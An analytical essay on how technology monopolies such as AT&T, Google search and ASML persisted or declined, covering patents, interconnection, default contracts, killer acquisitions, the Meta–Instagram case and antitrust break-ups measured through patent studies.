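IBM still leads in mainframes, and Windows still runs on most desktop and laptop computers. Rivals did not have to beat either product in its own market, because a larger market grew elsewhere. Suppose a company has 90% of a market worth 100, and then a new market worth 900 appears, in which it sells nothing. The company now has only 9% of the two markets combined, but a study that followed only the old market would count it as a lasting leader.

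A monopoly can also lose value without losing market share. In the early 1990s, smaller systems began to take work away from mainframes, and IBM had a financial crisis while it was still the leading mainframe maker.

Nokia and BlackBerry don't fit this pattern, because the iPhone and Android replaced their phones directly. Switching costs probably explain part of the difference. A bank that leaves its mainframe has to rewrite or move decades of software, while someone with a Nokia phone could buy an iPhone when their contract ended. Intel had both problems. Nvidia grew in a market where Intel had little to sell, and AMD took a large share of Intel's own markets with processors that TSMC manufactured.

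### Leaders that made the change

These companies are famous partly because they failed, so looking only at them makes failure seem more common than it is. The same companies got through other changes. In 1964 IBM replaced its separate lines of computers with a single compatible family, the System/360. The managers of all the existing lines opposed it, but senior management overruled them. The new machines became the most profitable product in computing. IBM also moved successfully into software services, and Microsoft into office applications and video games. Bresnahan and colleagues think these moves were easier because the old and new businesses had little reason to disagree about how to use the firm's reputation.

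Amazon began renting computing power to other companies in 2006, which threatened Microsoft's sales of software that companies ran on their own servers. Microsoft opened its own cloud service, Azure, in 2010 and let customers run the rival operating system Linux on it from 2012. In 2014 it made Satya Nadella, who had run the cloud business, its chief executive. Azure became the second-largest cloud service, behind Amazon's.

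Microsoft could sell Azure to companies that already bought its software, using the same sales staff and often the same contracts. This fits the idea that shared assets help when both businesses need the same things from them. But Azure also conflicted with the server software business, and this time the new business won. The theory can't be used to predict which side will win. At IBM in 1985, the outcome may have depended partly on timing. Mainframe sales were booming that year, and Bresnahan and colleagues think the mainframe managers would have had a much weaker case in 1978.

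Case histories can show that a mechanism operated and in what order things happened, but not how often that mechanism causes leaders to fall. Finding bitter internal conflicts at 80% of the leaders that lost their position would mean little if 80% of those that kept it had them too. Case histories also can't show what would have happened otherwise. An independent IBM PC company might have led the industry for decades, or it might have lost to Dell, as Compaq did.

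## Technology monopolies that lasted

AT&T dominated American telephone service for most of a century. Google has handled at least four in five American web searches since 2009, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Their histories help explain what protected them from rivals, especially where one of those protections ended, but can't show how often dominant firms last.

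### AT&T and its patents

Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876. The courts interpreted his patents so broadly that nobody else could legally make a telephone, as Mueller (1989) explains in *The Telephone War*. Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, agreed in 1879 to leave telephony to the owners of Bell's patents, according to *Telephomania* (2014). American Bell, the company that became AT&T, then had a monopoly. It charged high prices and mainly served the business districts of large cities. Its average return on investment in these years was nearly 46%, according to Gabel's *The Early Competitive Era in Telephone Communication, 1893-1920*.

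Bell's two main patents expired in March 1893 and January 1894, according to Mises Wire, a free-market publication. Thousands of independent telephone companies soon opened. The table uses Gabel's telephone counts.

| | Bell | Independents | Bell's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 0.27 million | None | 100% |
| 1902 | 1.32 million | 1.05 million | 56% |
| 1907 | 3.1 million | 3.0 million | 51% |
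| 1912 | 5.1 million | 3.6 million | 59% |
| 1968 | 87 million | 17 million | 84% |

Bell lost almost half of the market in 14 years, even though its network grew nearly twelvefold. Its average revenue per telephone fell from $88 in 1895 to $43 in 1907, and its return on investment dropped to about 8%. These declines came despite Bell's 17-year head start, the best city locations and some later patents, so the two expired patents had probably been its main protection.

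Bell had also neglected small towns and rural areas, where independent companies were strong. In 1902, independents were the only providers in 137 of the 1,002 American cities with telephone service. Bell might have lost less of the market if it had served these places earlier.

### How Bell recovered

Bell at first refused to connect its network to the independents'. A customer of one company couldn't call a customer of the other, so many businesses paid for two telephones. In Katz and Shapiro's model, refusing to connect helps the larger network. Gabel thinks it helped Bell too, because an independent without long-distance connections could offer calls only within its own territory. In 1899 independents planned a long-distance network of their own, but their main backer withdrew at the request of the banker J.P. Morgan.

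Mueller argues that Bell's refusal to connect with the independents made competition stronger. Each side raced to sign up customers and towns that the other couldn't reach, and kept prices low to do so. From 1902 to 1910, over half of the exchanges in cities of more than 5,000 people had a competitor in the same city. Bell's share fell throughout the years when it mostly refused to connect, which fits Mueller's account better than Gabel's. Many independents didn't want to connect either, because exclusive access to their own customers was their best way to compete.

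Bell changed its strategy around 1907, when a group of bankers took control and made Theodore Vail its president. The company began to connect more freely with independents that didn't compete with its local exchanges. Suppose a region has 100 towns of equal size, and Bell serves 60 of them. The independents in the other 40 have connected their networks to one another. If 20 of those independents also connect to Bell, Bell's customers can reach 80 towns, while customers of the other independents can still reach only 40. Each of the 20 has a good reason to connect, since its customers can then call all 100 towns. But these connections weaken every independent that competes with Bell.

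The share of independent telephones outside Bell's territory that were connected to Bell rose from 25% at the start of 1907 to 79% by October 1909. Antitrust law helped Bell. The United States Telephone Company, an independent long-distance firm, had exclusive contracts with hundreds of local exchanges in Ohio and Indiana. It sued over Bell's connections to those exchanges, but an Ohio court ruled that its own contracts were monopolistic. Bell also cut its long-distance prices in parts of Ohio, where its traffic rose by 53% and its revenue fell by 12%. Bell could afford that drop in revenue more easily than a small rival could.

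Bell's advantage was that its customers could reach almost everyone nearby. Historians have often credited its recovery to its long-distance technology, but Mueller doubts this because 99% of calls at the time went less than 100 miles, and Bell had no controlling patents on the technology for those calls.

Bell also reduced competition by buying rival telephone companies. At the start of 1907, it faced a competing exchange in 59% of the cities of 5,000 or more people where it operated. By October 1913, that share had fallen to 37%. Under threat of an antitrust case, Bell's parent company, AT&T, promised that year to stop buying direct competitors, but Congress allowed such mergers again in 1921.

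### From competition to regulation

By 1915, many customers wanted a single telephone system. In a referendum in Los Angeles that year, 63,194 people voted to make the city's two telephone companies connect their networks, and 14,921 voted against. But a city engineer had estimated that a connection would cost $400,000 to build and at least $500,000 a year to run, and had recommended a merger instead. The companies merged in 1917.

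State commissions then kept new competitors out. Ohio's commission turned down a company that offered a village lower prices, even though the village government supported the company. Vail had been arguing since 1907 that public control should replace competition. The Federal Communications Commission took over regulation of AT&T in 1934, according to the encyclopaedia article *Bell System*, and the monopoly lasted until the US government broke up the company in 1984. Mueller counts about 70 years of monopoly before the break-up.

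Economies of scale are a weak explanation for Bell's telephone monopoly. Mueller found that large exchanges cost more to run than small ones, and that Bell wanted mergers partly to raise prices. Customers gained because one subscription now reached everyone, but separate companies could have provided this by connecting their networks. Gabel thinks that the industry would have stayed more evenly divided if they had done so from the start.

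### Google's defaults and data

In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general web search. Google handled 80% of American searches in 2009. In 2020 it handled nearly 90% of all searches and almost 95% of those on mobile devices. Microsoft's Bing was second with about 6%.

Much of the case was about defaults, the search engines that phones and browsers use unless the user changes them. Google paid Apple, other phone makers, mobile networks and browser companies a share of its advertising revenue to be the default. It paid them $26.3 billion in 2021. About half of all American searches went through the defaults Google had paid for, and another 20% went through copies of Google's Chrome browser that people had downloaded.

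Google can usually outbid a rival for these deals. An expert witness revealed at the trial that Apple received 36% of the revenue from Google searches in its Safari browser. At that rate, if Google earns $10 from a set of searches, it pays Apple $3.60. A rival that would earn $5 from the same searches would have to give up 72% of its revenue to match the offer. As in Gilbert and Newbery's model of pre-emption, the incumbent can pay more because winning is worth more to it.

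More searches also give a search engine more data, because it records which results people click and uses this to improve its rankings. Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. The extra data help most with rare searches. The judge found that these advantages reinforced one another, because the payments brought in searches, and the searches improved the product and raised the advertising revenue that funded the payments.

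### Whether Google wins on quality

Google responded that people use its search engine because it is better. The judge agreed that it had long been the best, particularly on mobile devices. Mozilla's experience also supports Google's argument. It made Yahoo the default in its Firefox browser in 2014, then went back to Google three years later.

Bing had about 80% of searches in Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, but only 6% overall. Search quality doesn't explain this difference. Some people may use Edge because they like Microsoft's products, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap. Google itself estimated that it would lose 60–80% of its iPhone searches if Apple chose a different default. It also found in 2020 that it could make its search results significantly worse without losing revenue.

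An experiment in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2025), by Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, helps to separate the explanations. Making Google users on desktop computers choose a search engine raised Bing's share by only 1.1 percentage points. This seems to support Google's defence, but 33% of those paid to use Bing for two weeks wanted to keep it afterwards, and many people whose default was changed to Bing never changed it back. The researchers estimated that Bing's share would rise by about 15 percentage points if people judged its quality correctly and faced no obstacles to switching.

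Data seemed to matter less. The researchers estimated that giving Microsoft all of Google's data would raise the rate at which people click on Bing's results from 23.5% to 24.8%. Google would therefore probably still lead without its contracts, at least on desktop computers, but by a smaller margin. The experiment can't show what would have happened if rivals had been able to win the defaults 15 years earlier and invested more as a result.

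### Search in the age of AI assistants

In 2024 the research firm Gartner predicted that AI chatbots would cut traditional search volume by 25% by 2026 (Collins, 2026, *AI Is Not Killing Google*). Google's share of search has hardly changed. *Google dominance is cracking in the AI era* (Stan, 2026) put it at 90% in June 2026 and reported record revenue for the company.

Southern (2026), in *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*, reports that 95% of ChatGPT users still use Google, but also that other research has found fewer searches and clicks. Both can be true, because people can keep using Google while taking some of their questions to ChatGPT.

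Google's share of search also leaves out questions that people ask chatbots instead. Suppose people used to type 1,000 questions into search engines, and Google received 900 of them. If 200 of these questions move to chatbots, and every search engine loses the same proportion, Google receives 720 of the remaining 800. Its share of search is still 90%, but it receives only 72% of all 1,000 questions.

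Google may win some of those questions back. In May 2026 it introduced a redesigned search page with a search box that accepts longer questions, pictures and files. *Google seeks to reinvent search as AI competition intensifies with OpenAI* (EMARKETER, 2026) calls this the company's biggest search redesign in 25 years. Google's assistant, Gemini, has also gained users. ChatGPT had over a billion monthly users in June but less than half of the market for AI assistants, according to *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026). So far, assistants seem to have taken some of Google's searches without reducing its share of search or its total revenue.

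### ASML's two decades of development

ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Shorter wavelengths can print smaller features. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced chips use 193-nanometre light, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5-nanometre light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so EUV machines must work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. They make the light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second.

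Researchers in Japan and the United States were working on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography in the 1980s, before ASML did. In 1997 Intel and other chipmakers began funding EUV research at American national laboratories, and ASML joined them in 1999. Its Japanese rivals Nikon and Canon stayed outside the group and eventually gave up on EUV machines. ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers didn't use EUV for large-scale production until about 2018. A company that entered when ASML did would have waited almost 20 years to find out whether it had a useful product.

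ASML's customers helped to pay for the work. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to buy a combined 23% of ASML for about €3.9 billion and to give it another €1.4 billion for research. ASML spent some of its money on securing its suppliers. It bought Cymer, which made the light sources, in 2013, and in 2016 it agreed to buy 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its mirrors. Trumpf, another German company, supplies the lasers. ASML would struggle to replace Zeiss or Trumpf, but a rival would also have to find or create suppliers as good.

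ASML's machines improved partly because customers used them. Some faults appear only when a machine runs day and night in a factory, where ASML's engineers work alongside the chipmaker's. Chipmakers and their suppliers also had to develop new masks and light-sensitive coatings. A new rival would need a customer willing to go through this process with an unreliable machine instead of buying a reliable one from ASML.

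Money is a smaller obstacle. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. A rival that spent as much and sold 100 machines would have to recover €60 million on each, but a single machine can cost around €200 million. Large companies and governments could afford the research, but they would still lack ASML's years of experience.

### China's attempts to catch up

The Dutch government, under pressure from the United States, has never let ASML sell an EUV machine to China. These export controls keep Chinese chipmakers from gaining experience with the machines, but they also reduce ASML's sales and give China a strong reason to build its own EUV machines. ASML still sells older machines there, and China provided about 16% of its sales in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking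 tools, source says* (2026).

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. It could produce EUV light but hadn't yet made working chips. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate prototype of a light source. The company claims that 90% of its components are Chinese and promises a commercial version in three to five years. Experts doubt China can build a commercially viable EUV machine within a decade, according to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026).

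Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that the new light source has an output of 15 watts. ASML's first machines for large-scale production used about 250 watts of light and could print around 125 wafers, the discs from which chips are cut, an hour. If speed depended only on the power of the light, 15 watts would be enough for seven or eight wafers an hour. A working machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and moving parts, so a stronger light source would solve only part of the problem.

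China has made more progress with DUV. The Straits Times reported in July 2026, citing one source, that a Shanghai company had started mass-producing advanced DUV machines for delivery to major Chinese chipmakers in 2026. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, more cautiously describes a move towards "limited commercial deployment". Machines that have been delivered may not work well enough for factory use. Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean EUV specialist quoted by Jo, said that China had announced an earlier DUV machine years ago and that he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

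Chinese chipmakers can also partly work around ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has used deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines to make chips that other companies would normally make with EUV, by printing a layer in several passes. The extra steps raise costs and leave more room for defects, so DUV is not a good substitute for EUV.

### What depends on courts and governments

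The three companies relied on different protections, and some of these would have lasted without any help from the state.

| Cause | AT&T | Google search | ASML | Role of courts and governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal protection | Patents until 1894, later regulators that blocked entry | Minor | Patents, though know-how matters more | Essential |
| Denial of interconnection | Refused to connect with competing exchanges | Minor | None | Can require connection |
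| Contracts and purchases | Bought rivals and made connection agreements | Paid to be the default | Bought Cymer and part of a Zeiss subsidiary | Can enforce or forbid them |
| Scale | Minor | Spreads its costs over far more searches than rivals | Spreads research costs over every machine sold | Small |
| Accumulated know-how | Minor by 1907 | Search engineering and data from past searches | The main cause | Small once a firm has it |
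| Network effects | The main reason customers accepted a monopoly | Weaker, through data | Weak, through shared learning | Can reduce them by requiring connection |

AT&T depended most on the state. It lost nearly half the market after its patents expired, then regained much of it through its own tactics. But a thousand places still had competing telephone companies after the First World War. Mueller thinks both telephone companies in Los Angeles could have stayed in business indefinitely if the city had let them charge reasonable prices. Without regulators, AT&T might still have been the largest telephone company for decades, but probably with many more competitors.

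Google kept rivals out without needing a government's help. Its contracts were private, though they could last only as long as the courts allowed. Its engineering, scale and reputation don't depend on those contracts, so a court could end every payment under them and still leave Google well ahead.

ASML's lead would be the hardest for a court to end. A judge could cancel its patents, but a rival would still have to learn how to build the machines and find suppliers that could make the parts. Governments mattered more at the beginning, when American national laboratories did much of the early research and ASML gained access to it. If governments lifted the export controls now, ASML would sell more machines and Chinese chipmakers would have less reason to buy from a local rival, so ASML's monopoly might last longer.

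## Buying up challengers

AT&T won back part of its lost market by buying competing telephone companies. A leader can also buy a challenger earlier, before it has many customers or even a finished product. If leaders could do this reliably, they would end up owning the start-ups most likely to replace them.

### Killer acquisitions in the drug industry

A firm can profit by buying a product and abandoning it. For example, a monopolist might earn 100 while a start-up needs another 25 to finish a competing product. Launching it would earn the start-up 50 and cut the monopolist's profit to 30, so the project is worth 25 to the start-up. If the monopolist owned both products, it would earn 120, but only 95 after paying to finish the new one, so it would do better to buy the project and drop it. Any price between 25 and 70 leaves both sides better off. The monopolist buys the project to pre-empt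 competition, then drops it because of the replacement effect.

Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, looked for such deals among more than 16,000 drug projects. A drug's development milestones are visible whoever owns it, so the researchers could follow the same project before and after a sale. They counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project aimed at the same kind of condition and using the same mechanism. They compared these purchases with other purchases.

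Overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to show continued development after the sale, with no detectable difference before it. The gap was concentrated where the buyer had few competitors and where its own drug was far from losing its patent, since a new rival would have cost the buyer most in those cases. Overlapping deals also clustered just below the value at which companies had to notify US antitrust authorities.

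Cunningham and colleagues tested several innocent explanations. The result also held for targets with a single drug, so buyers keeping only the best of a target's projects can't fully explain it. Only 22% of the inventors went to work for the buyer, which suggests that hiring the scientists wasn't the main motive. Buyers also don't seem to have been picking up failing projects cheaply, since overlapping projects hadn't slowed down before the sale and their owners hadn't sold for less.

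The researchers estimated that 5.3–7.4% of all the acquisitions, or about 46–63 a year, were killer acquisitions. A simplified calculation gives a similar figure. If killed projects never continue, and other overlapping projects continue as often as non-overlapping ones, a 23.4% shortfall means that 23.4% of overlapping deals were killer acquisitions. If a quarter of all deals overlapped, that would be about 6% of the total.

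Economists Incorporated, in *"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, noted that only about 20% of acquired drug projects were developed any further, with or without an overlap. At that rate, a 23.4% reduction means about 15 projects in 100 continue instead of 20, and some of the other five would have failed later. The study is good evidence that killer acquisitions happen, but not that they usually decide who leads a drug market.

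### Acquisitions by technology firms

Software is harder to study this way. A technology company may close an app it has bought but move the engineers and features into its own product, so a discontinued app isn't necessarily a lost innovation. Axel Gautier and Joe Lamesch examined 175 acquisitions that Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft made between 2015 and 2017. The buyers discontinued most of the products, at least under their original names, but Gautier and Lamesch found only one deal that might have been a killer acquisition.

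In *Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions*, Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe (2025) studied 1,190 start-up acquisitions by eight firms. The staff figures below cover only the deals for which employees' careers could be traced.

| Buyer | Acquisitions | Targets with a patent | Target's staff still there after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 260 | 24% | 42% |
| Microsoft | 236 | 31% | 43% |
| Cisco | 222 | 35% | 49% |
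| Apple | 126 | 36% | 53% |
| Amazon | 103 | 23% | 39% |
| Facebook | 102 | 17% | 44% |
| Intel | 97 | 57% | 44% |
| Qualcomm | 44 | 70% | 50% |

Patenting in a start-up's technical field usually kept rising after one of these firms bought it, whereas we would expect it to fall if the firms mainly bought start-ups to suppress their technology. But patenting had already been rising before the acquisition, and in fields with no further acquisitions it then declined relative to fields the eight firms had left alone. Other companies cited the acquired patents more often after the sale. The increase was smaller when more of the start-up's staff stayed, perhaps because people who leave take their knowledge to other firms.

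Ederer and colleagues conclude that most of these deals combined complementary technologies, though they don't rule out killer acquisitions in individual cases. We can't learn much about Facebook from their patent results, because 83% of the companies it bought had no patents. Patenting in a field can also thrive after its most promising independent challenger has been acquired. The buyer removes a competitor whether it develops the rival's product or shuts it down.

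### The kill zone and the incentive to be bought

Acquisitions could also affect start-ups that nobody has bought. Some investors describe a "kill zone" around the large platforms, in which they avoid funding new companies. Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales proposed an explanation based on early users. Suppose a user values the effort of switching to a new app at 5 and the benefit at 2 a year. Switching is worthwhile if the app will stay independent for several years. But if the user expects a platform to buy the app within a year and offer its features to everyone, the user is better off waiting. The app then gains fewer users, and investors have less reason to fund it.

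Sai Krishna Kamepalli, Raghuram Rajan and Luigi Zingales found that venture capital investment in a sector fell by over 40%, relative to the software industry overall, in the three years after Google or Facebook made a major acquisition there. But this result is based on only a handful of acquisitions. Platforms may also tend to buy when enthusiasm for a sector is at its peak, in which case investment would probably have fallen anyway. Tiago Prado and Johannes Bauer studied a much larger set of deals and found that venture funding rose for a while afterward. The evidence is therefore weak for a general "kill zone" around dominant platforms, where investors avoid funding startups, though one might exist around particular products.

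The prospect of a sale can also encourage people to start companies. A start-up that costs 10 to launch might have a 10% chance of succeeding alone, which would be worth 60, and a 20% chance of being sold for 30. Its expected value is 12, so it's worth launching, but without the chance of a sale that value would be only 6 and nobody would launch it.

In *Entry and Acquisitions in Software Markets*, Eisfeld (2025) used a model of business software to estimate the overall effect. In the simulations, banning all acquisitions of start-ups reduced entry by about 16% in the average market (an earlier version, Eisfeld 2024, gave a range of 8–20% in some markets). But blocking only incumbents' expensive acquisitions slightly increased entry. If the model is right, a regulator could therefore stop leaders from buying their more mature challengers without discouraging new ones. However, the simulations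 count how many firms enter, which may be a poor measure of the threat to a leader because a single strong entrant could matter more than several weak ones.

### Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp

Facebook, now Meta, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In a February 2012 email quoted by Dataconomy, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "what we're really buying is time". He expected that buying Instagram and similar apps would give Facebook a year or more to integrate their features before a new competitor could approach their scale. The FTC did not block either deal, but it sued in 2020, alleging that Meta had bought the two companies to protect a monopoly.

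Meta won *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in November 2025 because the judge found that it now competes with TikTok and YouTube. The judge relied heavily on evidence of what people do when they can't use one of the apps or have a reason to use it less. In the experiment the judge found most persuasive, Meta's expert John List tracked 6,000 people's phones and paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. Those who were paid cut their use by about two-thirds.

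List then divided each app's share of the freed time by its earlier share of phone time. If an app had 10% of someone's phone time before the experiment and received 27% of the freed time, its ratio was 2.7. A ratio well above 1 suggests that people treat the app as a substitute.

| App that gained time | People paid to use Facebook less | People paid to use Instagram less |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4.0 | – |
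| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Snapchat, which the FTC considered Meta's main competitor, ranked below TikTok and YouTube in both groups. India's 2020 ban on TikTok gave similar evidence over a longer period. Nine months after it began, Indians were spending 150% more time on Instagram, while the increase was about 25% in a weighted average of similar countries without a ban. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, Americans spent 58–72% more time on Instagram than at the same time on earlier weekends.

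Six economists, including Salop, Collard-Wexler and Ederer, argue in their *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* (2026) that the judge misread this evidence and committed the "Cellophane fallacy", named after a 1956 case about Du Pont's packaging film. A monopolist raises its price until a further rise would drive away too many customers. At that price, customers look ready to switch, even to products that could not have kept the price at a competitive level. Meta's apps are free, but the advertisements users see are the equivalent of a price, and the share of posts that were advertisements in Facebook's mobile feed tripled between 2014 and 2022.

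The economists also object that an outage is very different from a small, lasting price rise. Candles don't limit what an electricity company can charge, even though people may light them in a power cut.

These are good reasons to doubt that the experiments settled the boundaries of the market, but less convincing reasons to doubt that TikTok was a serious challenger. As TikTok spread, young American adults cut their time on Facebook by a quarter, and Meta rebuilt both its apps around short videos in response.

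### What the Meta ruling leaves open

The judge did not decide whether the purchases had protected a monopoly in the past. The statute that the FTC used allows an injunction only against a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, which the judge took to mean that Meta had to be a monopolist at the time of the ruling. He accepted that the FTC's narrower market might still have existed in 2020. Salop and colleagues warn that this approach rewards companies for delaying a case until their market has changed.

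The FTC announced an appeal in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026). In May, it said in a filing that no other court had required proof of a violation at the time of the decision (quoted in MLex, *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta*, 2026). Meta replied in August that friends' posts now make up only a small part of its feeds (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). The FTC was still pressing its appeal in October.

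Meta's purchases didn't keep every challenger away. TikTok, which Meta didn't own, reached the United States six years after Facebook bought Instagram. But Instagram has probably helped Meta withstand TikTok, since it gained far more than Facebook did when TikTok was unavailable. An independent Instagram might have become another rival as large as TikTok, or stayed much smaller without Facebook's money and engineers.

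### Hiring the staff and licensing the technology

Since 2024, several large firms have each hired an AI start-up's leaders and licensed its technology without buying the company. The payments below are press estimates.

| Date | Large firm | Start-up | Payment | The start-up afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Microsoft | Inflection AI | $650 million | Turned from its own chatbot to business customers |
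| August 2024 | Google | Character.AI | $2.7 billion | Gave up building its own large models |
| July 2025 | Google | Windsurf | $2.4 billion | Sold what remained to another start-up, Cognition |
| December 2025 | Nvidia | Groq | $20 billion | Kept its cloud service, under a new chief executive |
| January 2026 | Google | Hume AI | Not disclosed | Kept supplying voice technology to other companies |

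These deals are quicker than a merger and may avoid merger review, though regulators can still treat them as mergers. The UK's CMA decided in 2024 that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as one, but cleared it because it saw no serious threat to competition.

Inflection and Character.AI both stopped competing to build the most capable general models, much as a drug company might drop a project it had bought. But both might have stopped anyway, because training such models was becoming extremely expensive. Cunningham and colleagues could check whether drug projects had slowed before their sale and compare them with thousands of others, but there have been too few AI deals for anyone to make a similar comparison yet.

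A hiring deal also gives the large firm less control than a purchase. The start-up can often license the same technology to others, and the people the large firm hired can leave. In the older technology acquisitions, more than half of the purchased company's staff left within three years.

### Sellers and regulators

A leader can't buy a challenger whose owners won't sell. In theory there is usually a price that suits both sides, but founders may expect their company to become worth far more than the leader will pay. Facebook turned down $1 billion from Yahoo in 2006, and Snapchat turned down $3 billion from Facebook in 2013. In 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, an AI start-up led by Ilya Sutskever and Daniel Gross. When Sutskever refused, Meta hired Gross.

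Buying challengers also gets expensive when there are many of them. The monopolist in the drug example would pay up to 70 in total to protect its profit, and each start-up would want at least 25. It could afford to buy two, but not three, which would cost at least 75. A reputation for buying rivals would also encourage more people to start companies that compete with it.

Regulators can stop acquisitions. Qualcomm abandoned its $44 billion bid for the Dutch chipmaker NXP in 2018 after failing to win China's approval. Amazon dropped its $1.4 billion purchase of the robot vacuum maker iRobot in January 2024, after the European Commission said it intended to object, according to the Federalist Society's *When Facts Bear Out Theory*. Small deals have been easier to complete unnoticed, but the European Union now requires the largest platforms to report every planned purchase of a digital company.

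## What happened when governments intervened

Governments can also force a firm that already dominates its market to share its technology, change its contracts or split up. If rivals do much better after a court removes one of the firm's protections, its dominance probably depended on that protection.

Telephone technology was improving quickly in the 1980s, so a rise in telephone patents after AT&T's break-up could have happened without it. Economists therefore compare the affected technologies with similar ones that the court's order did not affect. If patents rise from 100 a year to 130 in the affected fields and from 100 to 110 in the similar ones, the estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or 20 patents a year. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the order. Researchers can't observe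 that directly, but they can check whether the two groups moved together before the order.

### Free patents in 1956

In 1949 the US government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, its manufacturing arm, which made over 90% of American telecommunications equipment. The Department of Defense relied on AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, and lobbied against a break-up. Under a settlement in January 1956, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license all its existing patents free to almost anyone and stay out of every business except telecommunications.

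The settlement made 7,820 patents free at once but did not change the company's structure, so researchers can study the effect of freeing the patents separately. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared Bell patents with others from the same year and technology class that had been cited equally often by later patents before the lawsuit. The figures here come from the 2017 working paper of the same name, which matched 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 others.

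Until 1954, other companies cited the two groups of patents at almost the same rate. The Bell patents began to receive more citations than the other group in 1955, after AT&T had offered to license them, and the gap closed in about 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired. Over five years, citations to Bell patents rose by 17%, or about 1,000. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% among large, old companies. Companies that gained nothing from the decree did not start citing Bell more, so a general surge of interest in Bell's technology is an unlikely explanation.

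About 42% of the patents were mainly useful in telecommunications, and Watzinger and colleagues found no increase there. A rival could now use Bell's technology to make a telephone, but AT&T's local companies refused to connect any telephone that Western Electric hadn't made. In 1974 Western Electric still had 82% of the market for telephone equipment.

Bell lost almost half of the telephone market after its first patents expired in the 1890s. The outcomes probably differed because the independent companies of the 1890s could sell telephone service directly to the public, while an equipment maker in 1956 needed AT&T as a customer. Taking away a leader's patents does little if the leader also controls access to buyers.

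The 17% may understate the lawsuit's effect, because AT&T began licensing its transistor patents on standard terms in 1952, while the case was pending. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger found that use of the transistor then spread much faster, and that a later cut in royalties had no further effect. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the 1949 lawsuit with helping to start the commercial semiconductor industry.

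### The break-up of AT&T

The government sued AT&T again in 1974. The Department of Defense again wanted a settlement, but William Baxter, the official in charge by the time of the trial, insisted on pursuing the case. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional companies on 1 January 1984. These companies had to give every long-distance company equal access to their networks, and they could buy equipment from anyone.

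In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) compared 232 technology categories in which Bell had been active with 6,144 related categories in which it had not. To estimate the breakup's effect on Bell's own patents, they compared Bell with a weighted average of other companies.

| Measure, 1982–1990 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| All US inventors' patents in Bell's fields | +19% (95% range: 7% to 31%) |
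| Number of distinct technologies with new patents | +9% |
| Patents by AT&T and the companies split from it | −24% |
| Highly cited patents by the same companies | +37% |

The overall increase was 1,065 patents a year, or about 2.6% of all patents granted to US inventors. Firms that had patented before accounted for 63% of it, so many capable competitors already existed. Research spending in the industry also rose, which suggests that firms weren't just patenting a larger share of the work they were already doing.

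The estimated fall in Bell's own patents is less certain. IBM makes up 49% of the weighted average that Bell is compared with, and the government dropped its case against IBM on the day it announced AT&T's break-up. If this encouraged IBM to patent more, the comparison exaggerates Bell's decline.

Patents measure innovation, not whether a leader keeps its customers, but the sales figures support the same conclusion. The share of equipment that the local companies bought from Western Electric fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. The number of American firms making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987. These figures have no comparison group, but it's hard to think of another reason the local companies would change suppliers so quickly.

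The break-up may also have weakened the replacement effect. An engineer at Bell Labs built an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T, then a monopoly, kept it secret because managers feared that customers would make fewer calls if they expected to be recorded. A firm with several rivals has more reason to sell such a machine, because one of them might sell it first.

Watzinger and Schnitzer estimated that the 1911 break-up of Standard Oil increased oil-related patents by 14.9%. Standard Oil controlled oil transport that its rivals needed, just as AT&T controlled local telephone lines that its rivals needed. These break-ups are therefore weak evidence about the effects of breaking up a leader that doesn't control something its rivals need.

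### IBM and independent software

No clean comparison shows what would have happened to IBM and Microsoft without the government's cases against them. Each case affected one company's main business for years, and the companies may have changed their behaviour long before any ruling.

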